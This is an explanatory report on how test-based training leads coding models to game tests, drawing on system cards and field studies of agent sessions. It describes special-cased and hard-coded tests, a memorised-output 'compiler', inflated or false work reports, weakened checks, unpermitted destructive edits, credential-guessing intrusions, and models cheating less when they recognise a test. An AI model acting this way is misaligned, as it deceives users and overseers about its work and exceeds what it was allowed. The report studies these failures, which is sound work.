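# How test-gaming coding models affect developers and the software they build

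## How test-based training shapes coding models

Coding models are language models that write and change computer programs. Their developers train them largely on tasks that an automatic check can mark as passed or failed, usually by running tests that programmers wrote for the software. This training makes a model better at passing tests, mostly because it learns to write better code. But it sometimes leads to *test gaming*, which is making tests or other automatic checks pass without achieving what the programmers wanted to check. Test gaming is a form of *reward hacking*, which means earning a high training score in a way the designers did not intend. As a result, people who use coding models can find wrong code that passes tests, weakened tests, hidden errors, false reports of success, and perhaps unrequested edits in their own projects.

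### Tests, pull requests and agents

A hotel booking site might use a small function, `days_between`, to count the nights of a stay. A *unit test* is a few lines of code that run one piece of a program on a known input and compare the result with the right answer. For example, a test could check that `days_between` returns 2 for a stay from 1 March to 3 March. The project's full collection of tests is its *test suite*. Suppose a hotel complains that the site undercharges for stays that cross the end of February in leap years. A programmer corrects the function, adds two tests (28 February to 1 March is two nights in 2024 and one night in 2023) and submits the change as a *pull request*, a proposal that colleagues review before they merge it into the shared code. Before the merge, the change must also pass *continuous integration* (CI), which automatically builds the program and runs the tests.

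A *coding agent* can do the programmer's work. It is a language model that carries out a programming task over many steps by reading files, editing them and running commands. The software that gives the model its tools, instructions and memory is its *harness*. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, is one example. Given the hotel's complaint, an agent would search the repository (the project's files and their history), find `days_between`, change it, run the tests, read the failures and try again. It would finish with a *work report*, its own account of what it did and what now works.

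The agent could make the two new tests pass in several ways, and CI would report the same result for each. It could implement the full calendar rule. It could treat every fourth year as a leap year, a mistake people also make, which will give wrong results in 2100. Or it could add a line that returns 2 whenever the dates are 28 February and 1 March 2024, which programmers call *special-casing*. That line handles only the test's input, so a guest who books the same nights in 2028 would still be charged for one.

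### From task to reward

*Verifiable-reward training* is reinforcement learning in which a program, such as a test suite, determines whether an answer earns a reward. Old pull requests suit this training because each comes with a problem, a solution and tests. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how the team turns them into training tasks for Alibaba's Qwen models. An automated pipeline splits the merged change into the fix and the tests, then restores the repository to its state before the fix. A script runs the tests to determine whether an answer passes. The script is valid only if it fails on the broken code and passes on the repaired code.

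Training then repeats a short cycle:

1. The model receives a task: the description of the problem and the old repository, in an isolated computing environment.
2. It makes an attempt, working as an agent over many steps. Developers typically collect several attempts at the same task.
3. The script runs the tests on the files as the attempt left them.
4. A pass earns a reward and a failure earns none.
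5. The training algorithm updates the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the steps in rewarded attempts become more probable.

Training rewards a pass however the model achieved it, so the calendar rule and the special-cased line earn the same reward. The update then strengthens whichever steps led to that reward. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* points out that training reinforces reward hacks by definition, since behavior that earns no reward is not a reward hack.

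How strongly it does so depends on how often honest work succeeds. Suppose, to take an invented case, that a model makes 100 attempts at a hard task. In 10 of them it special-cases the tests, which works 60% of the time. The other 90 are honest and pass 5% of the time. That gives 6 gamed passes and 4.5 honest ones on average, so gaming makes up 10% of the attempts and 57% of what the training reinforces. Suppose further, very crudely, that the next 100 attempts have the same mix as these passes:

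| | Gamed attempts | Honest attempts | Gamed passes | Honest passes | Gamed share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 10 | 90 | 6 | 4.5 | 57% |
| Second round | 57 | 43 | 34.3 | 2.1 | 94% |

The ratio of gamed to honest attempts grows twelvefold with each round, because a gamed attempt is twelve times as likely to pass (60% against 5%). Real updates are much smaller, but they shift the ratio in the same direction and have the same side effect, which is that developers who watch only the pass rate miss the loss of honest solutions. In this example, the pass rate rises from 10.5% to 36% while the number of honest solutions falls by more than half. On an easy task, the share of gamed attempts shrinks instead. If honest attempts pass 80% of the time, the first round yields 72 honest passes and the same 6 gamed ones.

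The Qwen Team trained Qwen-Turbo with and without a monitor, a system that reviewed the full record of each attempt and penalised suspicious shortcuts. Without the monitor, the pass rate could keep rising while the share of clean passes, those without a flagged shortcut, dropped sharply late in training. Averaged over three benchmarks, the unmonitored model passed by a flagged shortcut in 28.57% of attempts and cleanly in 40.22%. The monitored model's figures were 0.56% and 60.53%. Code from the flagged passes may still be correct, because many of the patterns the monitor looked for were ways of finding the fix that the project had already published. Copying a correct fix is still reward hacking, because the model is practising looking up the answer.

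The Qwen Team also counted suspicious behaviours in Qwen-Turbo's attempts at its training tasks. In 30% of attempts, the model overfitted to tests it could see. These attempts passed, and so earned the reward, 51.62% of the time, compared with an average of 59.99%. The lower rate doesn't show that gaming was less effective than honest work, because the comparison pools easy and hard tasks. If the model overfits mainly on tasks where honest attempts are failing, its overfitted attempts could pass less often than average even if gaming improved its chance of reward on those tasks.

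### Why tests miss part of the specification

The *specification* is what the user wants the code to do, whether or not anyone has written it down or tested it. A test suite checks a finite number of cases from it. In the booking example, nobody tested 2028, 2100, or a departure date before the arrival date, and the hotel probably wouldn't have thought to mention them. The Qwen Team observes that people often cannot state everything they expect until they see a result that violates it.

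Tasks made from old pull requests leave out more of the specification. The people who wrote the original fix may have relied on conversations, project conventions or a maintainer's preferences, and little of that appears in the task description. The team found descriptions only a few words long and others that referred to private Slack discussions. Some tests checked behaviour unrelated to the described problem. Others required the exact output of the original code, including its typos.

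Such a test also fails correct solutions, so the training penalises correct work. An agent working honestly can't infer a misspelling that the task never mentions. It can pass only by copying the expected output from the test, if it can see the test.

Developers can filter out bad tasks, though not reliably. The Qwen Team built an AI judge to do this and compared it with human annotations. Given worked examples and the original fix, the judge scored about 91 out of 100 on whether a description was clear, but only 81 on whether the tests matched it (the scores are F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms). The team also found a much larger share of low-quality tasks among those the model never solved. This is relevant to the invented example above because some tasks have a low honest pass rate due to wrong tests, and on those tasks gaming the tests is rewarded.

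### From training to a user's repository

An agent that learned to special-case tests during training can do the same on a real project, even though the user gives it no reward and the session does not update the model. The model still has the parameters that training produced. If training made special-casing more probable after a run of failed tests, it remains more probable when a similar run of failures occurs on a user's machine. This can happen without the agent seeking a reward at that moment.

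There are signs that models carry assumptions about scoring into their work. Developers publish a *system card* with a new model to describe how they tested it. For the *System Card* (2026) of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, Anthropic examined the reasoning the model wrote during training. At the start of reinforcement learning, most of the long coding attempts contained reasoning about a grader that the prompt had not mentioned. Anthropic does not think most of these cases involved gaming.

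The same card documents a case of apparent transfer in detail, although it concerns agents that operate a graphical desktop. A small fraction of the training tasks opened on a login screen without supplying a suitable password. Attempts that guessed common credentials did better, so training reinforced guessing. Anthropic then built new test environments whose training counterparts did not have this flaw, and withheld the credentials. The model tried to guess them in every run, and in about 20% of runs it attempted more serious intrusions. Anthropic concludes that the habit had generalised. The evidence is weaker than it could be, because every other Claude model in the comparison also guessed every time, and none of them is known to have trained without such tasks. A follow-up audit found that around half of the desktop environments either rewarded hacking or left an opening for it, and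 Anthropic removed them from future training until it could improve them.

A user's experience supports this. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes months-old models (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6) that oversold unfinished work and cheated on very hard tasks without making it clear. The author thinks that training probably reinforced this behaviour and that it carried over into use, but mainly blames the grading of tasks that are hard to check, where test suites help little. False reports may therefore have a somewhat different cause from special-cased code. The author also stresses that long unsupervised runs on very difficult projects are not typical use.

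Knowing how test-based training works isn't enough to identify the cause of a particular bad line of code. Human programmers also hard-code values and skip tests, and models learn from their code. A model may also write a weak solution simply because it couldn't find a better one. Experiments that compare models before and after reward training, covered in a later section, are better evidence of the training's effects.

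### What developers have acknowledged since 2025

In February 2025, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that the model occasionally special-cased tests in harnesses such as Claude Code. Most often it returned the expected values directly, and sometimes it changed the tests to match its own output. It usually did so after several attempts to solve the problem properly had failed, e.g. because the tests made conflicting demands, which is when reinforcement learning would be expected to encourage special-casing. The model often left a comment in the code identifying the special case. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. User testing had missed it because it was rare in normal use, but automated classifiers found it in the training records, and Anthropic introduced partial remedies before the release.

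That account covers tests but not unrequested edits. The evidence linking those edits to training is thinner. Anthropic calls it "overeagerness" when a model goes too far in pursuit of a task, such as by deleting files or using access keys it should not touch. The Redwood author suspects that this behavior has a cause similar to that of the cheating.

By May 2025, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had a separate section on reward hacking. Taucher (2025) quoted the card's definitions in a forum discussion among users of the proof-checking language Lean: hard-coding means writing solutions that directly output the expected values, and special-casing means writing solutions that are not general enough. Anthropic later corrected the card's figures for a test built on impossible coding tasks.

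Impossible tasks became a standard measure of test-gaming because a model cannot pass them honestly. The rates are high by design and do not estimate everyday behaviour. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a rate of 37.5% for that model and 45.0% for the earlier Opus 4.6. With an added instruction against hacking, the rates fell to 20.0% and 37.5%, respectively. Newer models have since replaced both.

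In the September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the model cheated and earned a reward for it in about 0.06% of attempts on a large family of coding tasks. For earlier models, from Opus 4.6 through Fable 5, the rate ranged from 0.12% to 0.44%. The card counts only obtaining answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials as cheating, so special-casing a visible test would not count. Unrewarded cheating was far more common, flagged in roughly 20% to 28% of each model's attempts in a comparison on shared tasks. Much of the low figure for rewarded cheating may therefore reflect better-defended tasks. In 0.18% of attempts, a separate classifier found that the model's report of its work plainly contradicted what it had done, compared with 0.59% for Opus 4.6.

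Anthropic released the next version, Fable 5.2, on 9 November 2026. In its developer guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, the company acknowledges that the model sometimes ends its turn before a long task is done, more often at lower effort settings. It may then list what remains or offer to continue, so the user can at least see that the work is incomplete.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), an early outside test, measured an average cheating rate of about 10% for Fable 5.2 on a set of tasks with tempting shortcuts, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But in one task, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt included a sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same sentence had made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). Fable 5.2 also still misdescribed some of its solutions. peralice calls the work,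 which took only a couple of days, very tentative.

Anthropic's own audit gives some reason to take the complication seriously. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that internal readings linked an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. The figure for three recent predecessors was 32% to 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. If it makes the model more careful, as in peralice's one task, a low cheating rate in a test the model can recognise will understate how often it cheats in a user's repository.

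## What developers report and how often it happens

Many developers now publish records of their real work with coding agents, which avoid the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. These records show how often people object to an agent's work and what they object to, but they rarely show why the agent went wrong. They can therefore be used to estimate how often problems that may include test gaming occur, but not how often test gaming itself occurs.

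### SWE-chat

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collects the records of almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 public repositories. The developers had installed Entire.io, which saves each session alongside the code it produced, and had chosen to make the logs public. Each record contains the user's prompts and the agent's replies, file edits and commands. It also links the session to a *commit*, the set of changes the developer decided to keep, and marks which lines came from the agent. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code.

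Users interrupted Claude Code or pushed back against its work on 50.2% of prompts. They corrected it, rejected what it had done or reported that the result was broken. In one session, the agent said it had fixed a feature, and the user replied with a screenshot of it still failing. But the pushback label also covers users who change their minds or add a detail they had left out. A small language model assigned the labels, and it agreed with human annotators on whether a prompt was pushback in 79 of 100 cases. Another model rated the success of whole sessions from 0 to 100 and gave 87.5% of them at least 50, so users can object often even when the work is mostly useful.

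The April 2026 release of *SWE-chat* reported that 44% of the code agents wrote survived into commits. The September revision puts the figure at 59.4%. Between the two releases, the number of repositories grew from 205 to 707 and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 69%, so the increase may come from different users and tools as much as from better agents. The 59.4% is a share of all the lines agents wrote, including lines they later replaced themselves. Excluding those, 65.4% survived. Developers deleted 29.8% of the lines before committing.

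Code survival doesn't measure correctness, because developers may delete working code after choosing another design, or keep a line that special-cases a test if nobody notices it. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, 65.0% of the agent's lines survived, compared with 55.9% in sessions where human and agent shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher rate could reflect better code or less scrutiny.

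The sample also omits sessions in which the developer abandoned the agent's output entirely, because those never reach the public log. This probably makes agents look more successful than they are. The users are early adopters working on public code, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository.

### Seven kinds of complaint

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined what developers were objecting to. They combined the first release of SWE-chat with chat histories that developers had exported using another tool, SpecStory, for a total of 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. The language model GPT-5.4 read each session and recorded *episodes* in which the developer corrected the agent or pushed back, with quotations as evidence. A second pass removed claims that the conversation didn't support, e.g. that the agent had skipped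 a step it might have carried out outside the log. This reduced 29,896 candidates to 16,118 episodes. Two annotators checked 200 of them and judged 93% to be genuine.

GPT-5.4 then sorted the episodes into seven forms. The shares add up to more than 100% because about 30% of episodes have more than one label.

| Form | Share of episodes | Example | Could it be test gaming? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | 38.33% | Asked for a minimal change to one database column, the agent built a full migration workflow | Sometimes, e.g. if it changes tests against instructions |
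| Misread intent | 26.95% | Asked for pages, it built endless scrolling | No |
| Inaccurate self-reporting | 22.58% | It reported 10 of 10 tasks complete, and the feature failed on first use | Not by itself, but it can hide gaming |
| Faulty implementation | 17.82% | It added a test that expected the wrong year | Sometimes, if the code fits only the tests |
| Wrong diagnosis | 11.56% | It blamed old settings for errors in the current code | No |
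| Overreach | 10.20% | Asked why a slide was in landscape format, it changed the format | Only if the extra edits make a check pass |
| Execution error | 2.87% | It used a command that the user's system doesn't accept | No |

The forms that could include test gaming also include a great deal of ordinary failure. Constraint violations ranged from asking for confirmation after the user had said not to, to running destructive commands without permission. GPT-5.4 put 73.68% of them down to "instruction-following failure", a leftover category that describes the failure without explaining it. For nearly half of the inaccurate reports it couldn't determine a cause at all. An agent may have claimed success because training rewarded such claims, or because it misread an error message, and the conversation often looks the same either way. (A later section covers this question of cause, and another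 covers false reports in detail, including *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), which starts from claims that agents retracted when users challenged them.)

In 90.50% of episodes, the developer lost effort and trust but there was no technical damage. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one, the agent repeatedly changed the configuration of a login service and, according to the developer, destroyed existing user data. These shares are approximate because GPT-5.4 matched the experts' severity labels only 64% of the time.

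Tang and colleagues caution that the low damage doesn't show that agents are safe, since developers were catching the problems as they arose. Only 9.33% of episodes had a resolution visible in the logs. In 91.49% of those, the developer had to push back before the agent fixed the problem, and in 2.99% the agent corrected itself unprompted. This kind of supervision gets harder when people hand over longer tasks and watch less closely. Users tend to delegate more broadly in command-line sessions, where a larger share of the damage was already outside the code than in code-editor sessions, e.g. when an agent deployed the wrong page to a live site.

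### Fewer complaints, but a different mix

The number of episodes per user message fell from February 2025 to April 2026. Some of this decline may come from a shift toward command-line sessions, which became more common late in the period and had 0.051 episodes per message, compared with 0.132 in editors. Better models could also explain the decline, and the data can't separate the two effects.

Over the same months, constraint violations and inaccurate self-reports grew as a share of all episodes, while the shares for faulty code, wrong diagnoses and overreach shrank. Inaccurate self-reports could still have become less frequent, if episodes overall fell faster. For example, if episodes per 1,000 messages fell from 100 to 50, and those involving inaccurate self-reports fell from 20 to 15, their share would rise from 20% to 30%.

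The increase in constraint violations is better supported than the increase in inaccurate self-reports. Constraint violations grew significantly within both editor and command-line sessions, whereas inaccurate self-reports grew significantly only when Tang and colleagues pooled the two session types. Inaccurate self-reports are more common in command-line sessions (26.66% of episodes, compared with 20.36% in editors), so the growth of command-line use could account for part of the pooled trend.

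Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward correct code and claims of completion more readily than it rewards respecting a user's constraints or reporting honestly, which are harder to measure. That would fit the incentives of test-based training, but the logs contain no information about the models' training, so they can't confirm the explanation.

### What complaints miss

Counting complaints is a particularly bad way to find successful test gaming, because a user who sees only that the suite passes doesn't know that the agent special-cased a test. The problem appears in the data only if someone reads the code or the feature later fails, and they then mention it to the agent. Developers who fix a bad line or close the session without telling the agent aren't counted. Complaint data is therefore likely to be more complete for violated instructions than for small coding errors,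 which people often fix themselves.

To check the method, two annotators rated how completely GPT-5.4 had found the episodes in 30 sessions, giving it an average of 1.77 out of 2. That rating covers only problems that a developer raised in the log, so it doesn't measure how many went unmentioned.

SWE-chat has some direct evidence of faults in code that users accepted. Baumann and colleagues ran a security scanner on the repositories before and after each commit. Commits introduced 0.47 warnings per 1,000 lines where agents had written almost all of the code, compared with 0.12 where people had written all of it. Not every warning marks a weakness that an attacker could exploit, and a single rule about build configuration produced a third of the warnings. Still, developers committed this code, presumably often without noticing the problem.

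The number of complaints also depends heavily on how a study defines one. Baumann and colleagues recorded pushback after about 46% of prompts, while Tang and colleagues found about one episode per 20 messages in command-line sessions, most of them from the same dataset Baumann used. Baumann and colleagues counted every prompt that redirected the agent. Tang's method can combine several objections into one episode and discards those without enough evidence. Neither figure measures the share of an agent's work that is wrong.

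### Judging sessions without complaints

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the AI research lab Transluce, includes cases whether or not the user objected. Transluce used a language model to check about 8,600 full sessions for two behaviours. A little over half of the sessions came from SWE-chat, and the rest came from Transluce staff's own work. One behaviour was *overselling*, where the agent's messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work was more complete or better verified than the record supports. The other was weakening a check on the agent's own work without the user's permission. A case was rated severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live.

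| | SWE-chat: all cases | SWE-chat: severe | Transluce's sessions: all cases | Transluce's sessions: severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Weakened checks | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

In a mild case of overselling, an agent listed a menu link as "verified working" although it couldn't get past the login page to see it. In a severe case, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a product, but its question tool malfunctioned and returned 16 empty answers. The agent recorded about a dozen decisions as the user's own, and the user then asked where the answers had come from.

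The severe figures are more reliable because a second model tried to refute each severe verdict but not the milder ones. The total for overselling is high partly because a misleading claim counts even if the agent corrects it a few messages later. Rates also depend heavily on what is counted. Transluce flagged overselling in 34.5% of the sessions that used Claude Opus 4.6, while Anthropic's classifier found a plain contradiction in 0.59% of attempts.

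One user accounts for 41 severe cases of weakened checks, almost half of the total. The users with the next most have six each. Removing those 41 cases but keeping the session count the same would lower the rate from 1.9% to about 1.1%. But this user's projects had unusually explicit rules about code review, which gave the agent more rules to break. Many other sessions had no required review, so they lower the average but don't show whether an agent would have followed a review requirement. Some users may also have been content to skip the usual process.

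Weakening a check is closer to test gaming than anything in Tang's list, though the two are not the same. The category includes skipped human reviews as well as automatic tests. In severe cases, the agents often described the shortcut as pragmatic in their written reasoning, especially when they considered the change minor. This looks more like bypassing an inconvenient procedure than trying to pass off wrong code as correct, although the effect on the user can be similar.

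The rates are somewhat dated because more than three quarters of the SWE-chat sessions Transluce judged used Opus 4.6, an older model. Transluce also warns against comparing models on this data, since people used them for different tasks.

### Complaints outside the session

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, turned to what users tell each other. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI agents, mostly used for coding, and found 4,367 that described an agent mishandling a task. Those posts contained 6,623 separate failures, which they sorted into 23 categories in seven groups:

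- **Termination and resource failure (29.0%)** covers agents that run without making progress, waste money or stop too early.
- **Adherence failure (26.8%)** covers ignored instructions and departures from an agreed plan.
- **Misrepresentation (17.3%)** covers false accounts of the agent's actions, tools, environment or sources.
- **Autonomy boundary failure (15.7%)** covers acting beyond the task or without permission, and also asking for permission needlessly.
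- **Social norm violation (6.8%)** covers flattery, unjustified confidence and similar behaviour.
- **Exposure of information (2.5%)** covers leaks of private data.
- **Deceptive optimization (1.9%)** covers apparent success that misses the user's goal.

Deceptive optimization is the category closest to test gaming. In one post, a user asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and the agent set the tests to be skipped. The category also includes cases outside coding. For example, an agent measured on how fast it resolved customer support tickets marked them as resolved before the customers had confirmed that they were.

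In the largest category of misrepresentation, which accounts for 10.3% of all failures, the agent reports actions it never took. The agent could be covering up test gaming, but it could just as easily have lost track of its work. Running idle (15.4%), wasting resources (9.1%), leaking data and asking for needless permission are not test gaming, since none of them makes a check pass.

These shares don't show how common each failure is. People post about what annoys or surprises them, and Mittal and colleagues excluded cases where an agent simply couldn't solve a coding problem. They also surveyed 73 experienced users, who read short scenarios and said whether the same thing had happened to them. Across the 23 categories, the survey answers were almost uncorrelated with how often the failures appeared on Reddit.

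Only 4 of the 17 people asked about deceptive optimization reported experiencing it, compared with 13 of 17 for unjustified confidence. With so few respondents, the true share of such users who have experienced deceptive optimization could easily be 10% or 45%. Participants also tended to report less experience of the failures they considered harder to notice, so deceptive optimization may be rare, or users may often miss it.

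## Code that passes its tests but is wrong

Users don't report most wrong code that passes its tests, so researchers look for it by running tests the agent never saw, reading the agent's code, or asking a project's maintainers whether they would accept the code.

Suppose the hotel booking site wants to give 10% off stays of seven nights or longer. It asks an agent for the discount and supplies two tests, the last two lines here:

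```python
def stay_price(nights, nightly_rate):
    total = nights * nightly_rate
    if nights == 7:
        total = total * 0.9
    return total

assert stay_price(2, 100) == 200
assert stay_price(7, 100) == 630
```

Both tests pass, but a guest who books eight nights pays 800 instead of 720, and so pays 170 more than a guest who books seven. The condition should have been `nights >= 7`.

The agent here fitted its logic to the tested inputs. It could also have special-cased the second test, with a line that returns 630 for seven nights at a rate of 100. Or it could have patched a symptom instead of the cause. For example, if another function subtracts the dates in the wrong order, prices come out negative. Dropping the minus sign in `stay_price` would make the price tests pass, but the cleaning schedule would still receive a stay of minus seven nights. The agent could also have left out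 a requirement that no test covers, such as not applying the discount in August.

Most of these errors don't prove test gaming. A programmer can type `==` instead of `>=` or forget about August by accident. The hand-written 630 is harder to excuse as a mistake, because it isn't an attempt to calculate a discount. Readers of studies on wrong code that passes therefore need to ask whether the agent aimed at the tests or the tests were too thin to catch a mistake.

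### Visible tests and real use

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build 30 programs from scratch. The smallest was a parser for the JSON data format, with about 1,500 lines in its reference version, and the largest was an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Each agent received a written specification and visible tests that it could run while it worked. Each visible test covered a single feature. The held-out tests, which the agents could not see, combined these features as a real user would.

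For a database, one visible test might join two tables, another might group rows, and a third might filter the groups. A held-out test would do all three in one query. According to the specification, users will combine features in this way, and the reference version passes both sets of tests. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the pass rates on the visible and held-out tests the *reward hacking gap*. An agent that passes 95% of the visible tests and 60% of the held-out ones has a gap of 35 percentage points.

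Nearly all the agents came close to full marks on the visible tests and differed only on the held-out ones. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had an average gap of roughly 43 to 48 points between its visible and held-out scores, depending on the search strategy (the outer program that repeatedly asks the agent for a new version and decides which one to build on). Models with higher scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, tended to have smaller gaps, but even the strongest had one. All of these models are now several releases old.

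The gap also grew with program size. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks with fewer than 10,000 lines of reference code and 100 points on tasks with more than 25,000. The often-quoted rate of about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size is for the 90th percentile, so it describes bad runs rather than typical ones, and the fit is loose (R² = 0.21).

Some of that growth probably comes from the tests. The short tasks average 5,100 lines of reference code and 53 visible tests, while the long ones average 45,600 lines and 54 visible tests. The agent therefore gets about one visible test per 1,000 lines on a long task and about ten on a short one. Features can also interact in many more ways in a large program, and the visible tests check none of these interactions.

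### The compiler that memorised its tests

In the clearest case of gaming in *SpecBench*, OpenAI's agent Codex was asked to write a C compiler, which turns C source code into a program the computer can run. Codex instead compiled the visible test programs with GCC, the standard compiler already on the machine, and stored what they printed in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" computes a fingerprint of the source code, looks it up in the table and produces a program that prints the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

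An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The model also produced the table that cheated, and the search strategy in the surrounding software discarded the compiler because the table had a higher visible score. A user who keeps whichever version passes the most tests is selecting code in the same way.

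Deliberate exploits like this were rare. Zhao and colleagues found far more programs in which each feature worked alone but failed in combination with others. In one database, separate pieces of code handled joining, grouping and filtering without sharing information about the tables. The database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. They say the agent wasn't deliberately gaming anything here, but they still count the gap between the two scores as reward hacking.

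That label is too broad to distinguish gaming from error. An honest programmer of modest ability would also do better on simple tests than on combined ones, so limited ability may well explain why weaker models have larger gaps. The measure can also miss failures, because a compiler that doesn't work at all has a gap of zero.

Zhao and colleagues also tried adding tests of combined features to the visible tests. The gap on the SQL database task fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could do the work once the tests required it. But the gap on the C compiler task grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. Better tests help when the agent can do the work but the existing tests don't require it, and they help much less when the work is hard.

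Thin tests can also mislead careful people, even when there is no sign that the model gamed them. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote another C compiler, 186,000 lines long, under continuous human supervision. Its developers tested it on a collection of more than 900 C programs that compiler makers commonly use, and it passed every test. On the *SpecBench* compiler task, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Half of the held-out tests came from the collection its developers had used, so 83.3% is, if anything, too high. Almost all the failures involved invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two. The collection contains only valid programs, so nobody had checked whether the compiler rejected invalid ones.

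Letting an agent keep trying doesn't reliably close the gap. In an earlier experiment, the same team had three models speed up small programs for graphics chips, and measured each program alone and inside a full training run for an AI model. The difference between the two success rates grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. Some of the changes may have been real improvements that made no difference to the larger job, but the score the agents could see became a less reliable guide to performance in the full run as they kept working.

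### The right behaviour in the wrong place

Code can also behave correctly in every test without being what the user asked for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave agents a working data table written for React, a toolkit for building web pages. They asked for the same table in Angular, a rival toolkit, as a library that other programmers could use in their own projects. The 222 tests needed a page to click on, so they ran against a demo page that was supposed to use the library.

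The agents were two versions of GitHub's Copilot CLI, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. They never saw the tests' source code, but in two of the three conditions they could run the tests and see the name and result of each.

| Condition | Runs | Tests passed (of 222) | Runs in which the demo bypassed the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent cannot run the tests | 6 | 148 to 189 | 0 |
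| Agent can run them, and is told they are an aid and not the goal | 6 | 161 to 222 | 2 |
| Agent can run them, without that warning and with less guidance | 6 | 221 to 222 | 5 |

In seven runs, the agent put at least some of the tested behaviour, such as sorting or selecting rows, directly into the demo page, so the library's own version was missing or unused. To confirm this, Ma and colleagues disabled parts of the libraries. When they disabled the resizing code in the library from one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests for resizing columns still passed. The same change to a library that the demo did use made 12 of the 29 tests fail. In another run, the agent wrote no library, only a single file of 1,758 lines, but said in its work report that it had implemented the reusable parts.

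The exception in the middle row, the run that passed only 161 tests, had access to the tests but never ran them. It delivered a real but incomplete library, much like the runs without access. A user judging by the score would have rejected that library and accepted the demo that had no library behind it.

Ma and colleagues don't call this reward hacking, because a correct library passes all the tests. It does fit the definition of test gaming, since the tests were meant to check the library and the agent passed them without a complete one. Some of the agents' notes support that reading. In one, the agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe." But the work reports describe a complete library, so the agents may not have noticed what they had left out. Ma and colleagues leave open whether the failure is one of integrity or competence. The experiment shows that this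 happens, but with three runs per agent in each condition, it gives little evidence of how often.

### Old code that should have gone

Many repairs require removing code. If a complaint about one city's taxes reveals an outdated rule, for example, a developer might delete the rule, while an agent might keep it and add an exception for that city. The reported case then works, but the outdated rule still applies to every other city.

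*To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, graded with the projects' tests. It compared patches (sets of code changes) from five models with the developers' own repairs. A language model classified 494 of the 1,703 patches that passed (29.0%) as keeping code that the developer had removed and adding code to bypass it. In the most common form, the new code handles the reported case and the old code still handles everything else.

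Keeping the old code isn't always an error, since there may be more than one good repair. To see how much the tests were missing, Ebrahimi and colleagues took 34 tasks in which deletions made up at least a quarter of the developer's patch, and added a check that fails if a particular piece of the deleted code is still there. They then ran four newer models:

| Model | Passed the original tests | Also passed the removal check |
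|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.8% | 44.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.8% | 41.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 76.5% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52.9% | 29.4% |
| All four | 63.2% | 41.9% |

Of the 86 attempts that passed the original tests, 29 kept the code in question. That share doesn't measure how many repairs are wrong, because the check looks at the source code rather than what the program does, and would also fail a different repair that works. Tests from old pull requests can be too strict in the same way, as OpenAI notes. The 34 tasks also don't represent the whole benchmark.

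The results are better evidence of tests that check too little than of gaming. Benchmarks of this kind normally hide their grading tests from the agent, so it can't tailor its code to them. Working around the old code also did not seem to help patches pass. Patches that did so passed 72.2% of the time, compared with 85.2% for those that removed or replaced the old code, though they may have been more common on harder tasks.

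Ebrahimi and colleagues built a second benchmark of 200 tasks that only require deleting code from one file. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded on 79.0%. Explicitly telling the models to delete the code and not work around it changed their success rates by at most 2.5 points. Giving them the exact lines to delete helped much more (Opus 4.8 reached 97.7%, on a slightly smaller set of tasks), but some models then deleted too much. The models seem to have a weakness in editing that appears even when there are no tests to pass.

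Training may still be indirectly responsible. If the tests accept code that keeps the old logic, training on them does nothing to discourage keeping it. Ebrahimi and colleagues added examples of deletion to a small model's training data, amounting to 0.7% of the text. The share of tasks in which the model left required deletions undone fell from 80.4% to 66.5%, and its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 25.4% to 30.7%. They trained only one model this way, so the result is preliminary, but it suggests that the models have had too little practice at deleting code.

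### What maintainers would merge

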